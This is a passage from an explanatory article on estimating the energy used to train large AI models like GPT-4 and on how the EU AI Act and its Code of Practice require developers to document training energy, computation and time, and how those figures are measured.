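That leaves the GPU time and the power per GPU. Morand and colleagues' figures imply about 480 watts of server power per GPU, made up of the GPU's rated 400 watts and 80 watts for the rest of the server, which they multiply by a PUE of 1.2. If the lower estimate of 7.2 GWh also assumed 57 million A100-hours, each GPU and its share of the data centre would have drawn only 126 watts, far too little for training. At Morand and colleagues' power and PUE, 7.2 GWh corresponds to about 12.5 million A100-hours.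 The two estimates therefore almost certainly disagree about how many GPU-hours GPT-4's training took. The difference could come from assumptions about the FLOPs, the efficiency or the hardware, and only OpenAI could confirm the actual values.

Morand and colleagues compare their total of about 15,000 tonnes with another estimate of 12,000 to 15,000 tonnes. The other estimate covers only electricity, so it is fairer to compare it with their electricity-only figure of 12,200 tonnes.

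### What the EU requires

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, developers of general-purpose AI models, including large language models, must keep technical documentation that includes the model's energy consumption. If they don't know it, they can base the figure on the computing resources they used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

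The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these duties into a form. Developers can choose whether to sign the code. Those who do must record:

| Item | Precision |
|---|---|
| Training energy, measured or estimated | MWh, to at least two significant figures |
| Training computation, measured or estimated | FLOPs, to at least two significant figures |
| Training time | Calendar days and hardware days, to at least one significant figure |
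| Computation for a chosen task after training | FLOPs, to at least two significant figures |

One significant figure is too coarse for a good check on the energy. If a developer reported the example run's 2,458 H100-days as 2 × 10³, a reader would know only that the true value lies between about 1,500 and 2,500.

The public does not normally see these answers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees such models, can request them for itself or for national authorities, and both must keep them confidential. National authorities receive the FLOP count only to the nearest power of ten. The code encourages developers to consider publishing the information but does not require it.

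Developers of qualifying open-source models don't have to complete the documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. An important test for this is training computation, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, points out that energy use is not itself a criterion. Beam took 3.2 million GPU-hours to train, but its 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs would fall below the threshold.

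Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Fines can reach 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

### No fixed method of measurement

The Act allows the Commission to set measurement and calculation methods through a delegated act, a type of binding secondary law. Until it does, developers who use the form describe their own method, with a recommended length of 100 words for energy. The form doesn't specify which equipment or runs to include. For the example run, one developer could add up the GPUs' energy counters and report 38 MWh, while another could include the whole facility and report 80 MWh. Both could leave out failed runs and experiments.

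Irina Orssich, a Commission official, said in November 2024 that "it was hardly possible to measure" AI's energy use when lawmakers negotiated the Act (Euronews, 2024). Her colleague Kilian Gross said the Commission could put a measurement method into a delegated act once it had one.

In April 2026, the Commission opened a consultation for a study on AI energy use, which could also lead to an energy label, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). The consultation has closed, and Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes the work as preparation for a possible measurement framework. On 8 October, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, closed an inquiry into the subject. She encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data, according to the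 European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). In late 2026, developers therefore still appear to choose the method themselves.

The form also lets a developer enter "N/A" for training energy if a cloud or hardware company has not supplied critical information, but the developer must say what kind of information is missing. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, calls this a loophole that violates the Act, as Bertuzzi reports in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (2025).

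A developer who rents GPUs may not have access to the server's power meter or the data centre's PUE. But the bill normally lists the GPU type and hours, so the developer can make a rough energy estimate from rated power. The Act already accepts estimates based on computing resources, so the exemption seems necessary only in unusual cases.

Voluntary standards offer more detailed methods. The G7's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026) lists several that cover training. IEEE P7100, from an engineering association, measures energy in kilowatt-hours and efficiency in FLOPs per kilowatt-hour, and includes ways to separate AI work from other jobs on shared machines. ITU-T L.1801, from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, covers the whole life cycle, including raw materials. The Green Software Foundation's method calculates emissions per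 unit of useful output. These standards differ in what they include, so a developer who follows one still has to name it alongside the result.
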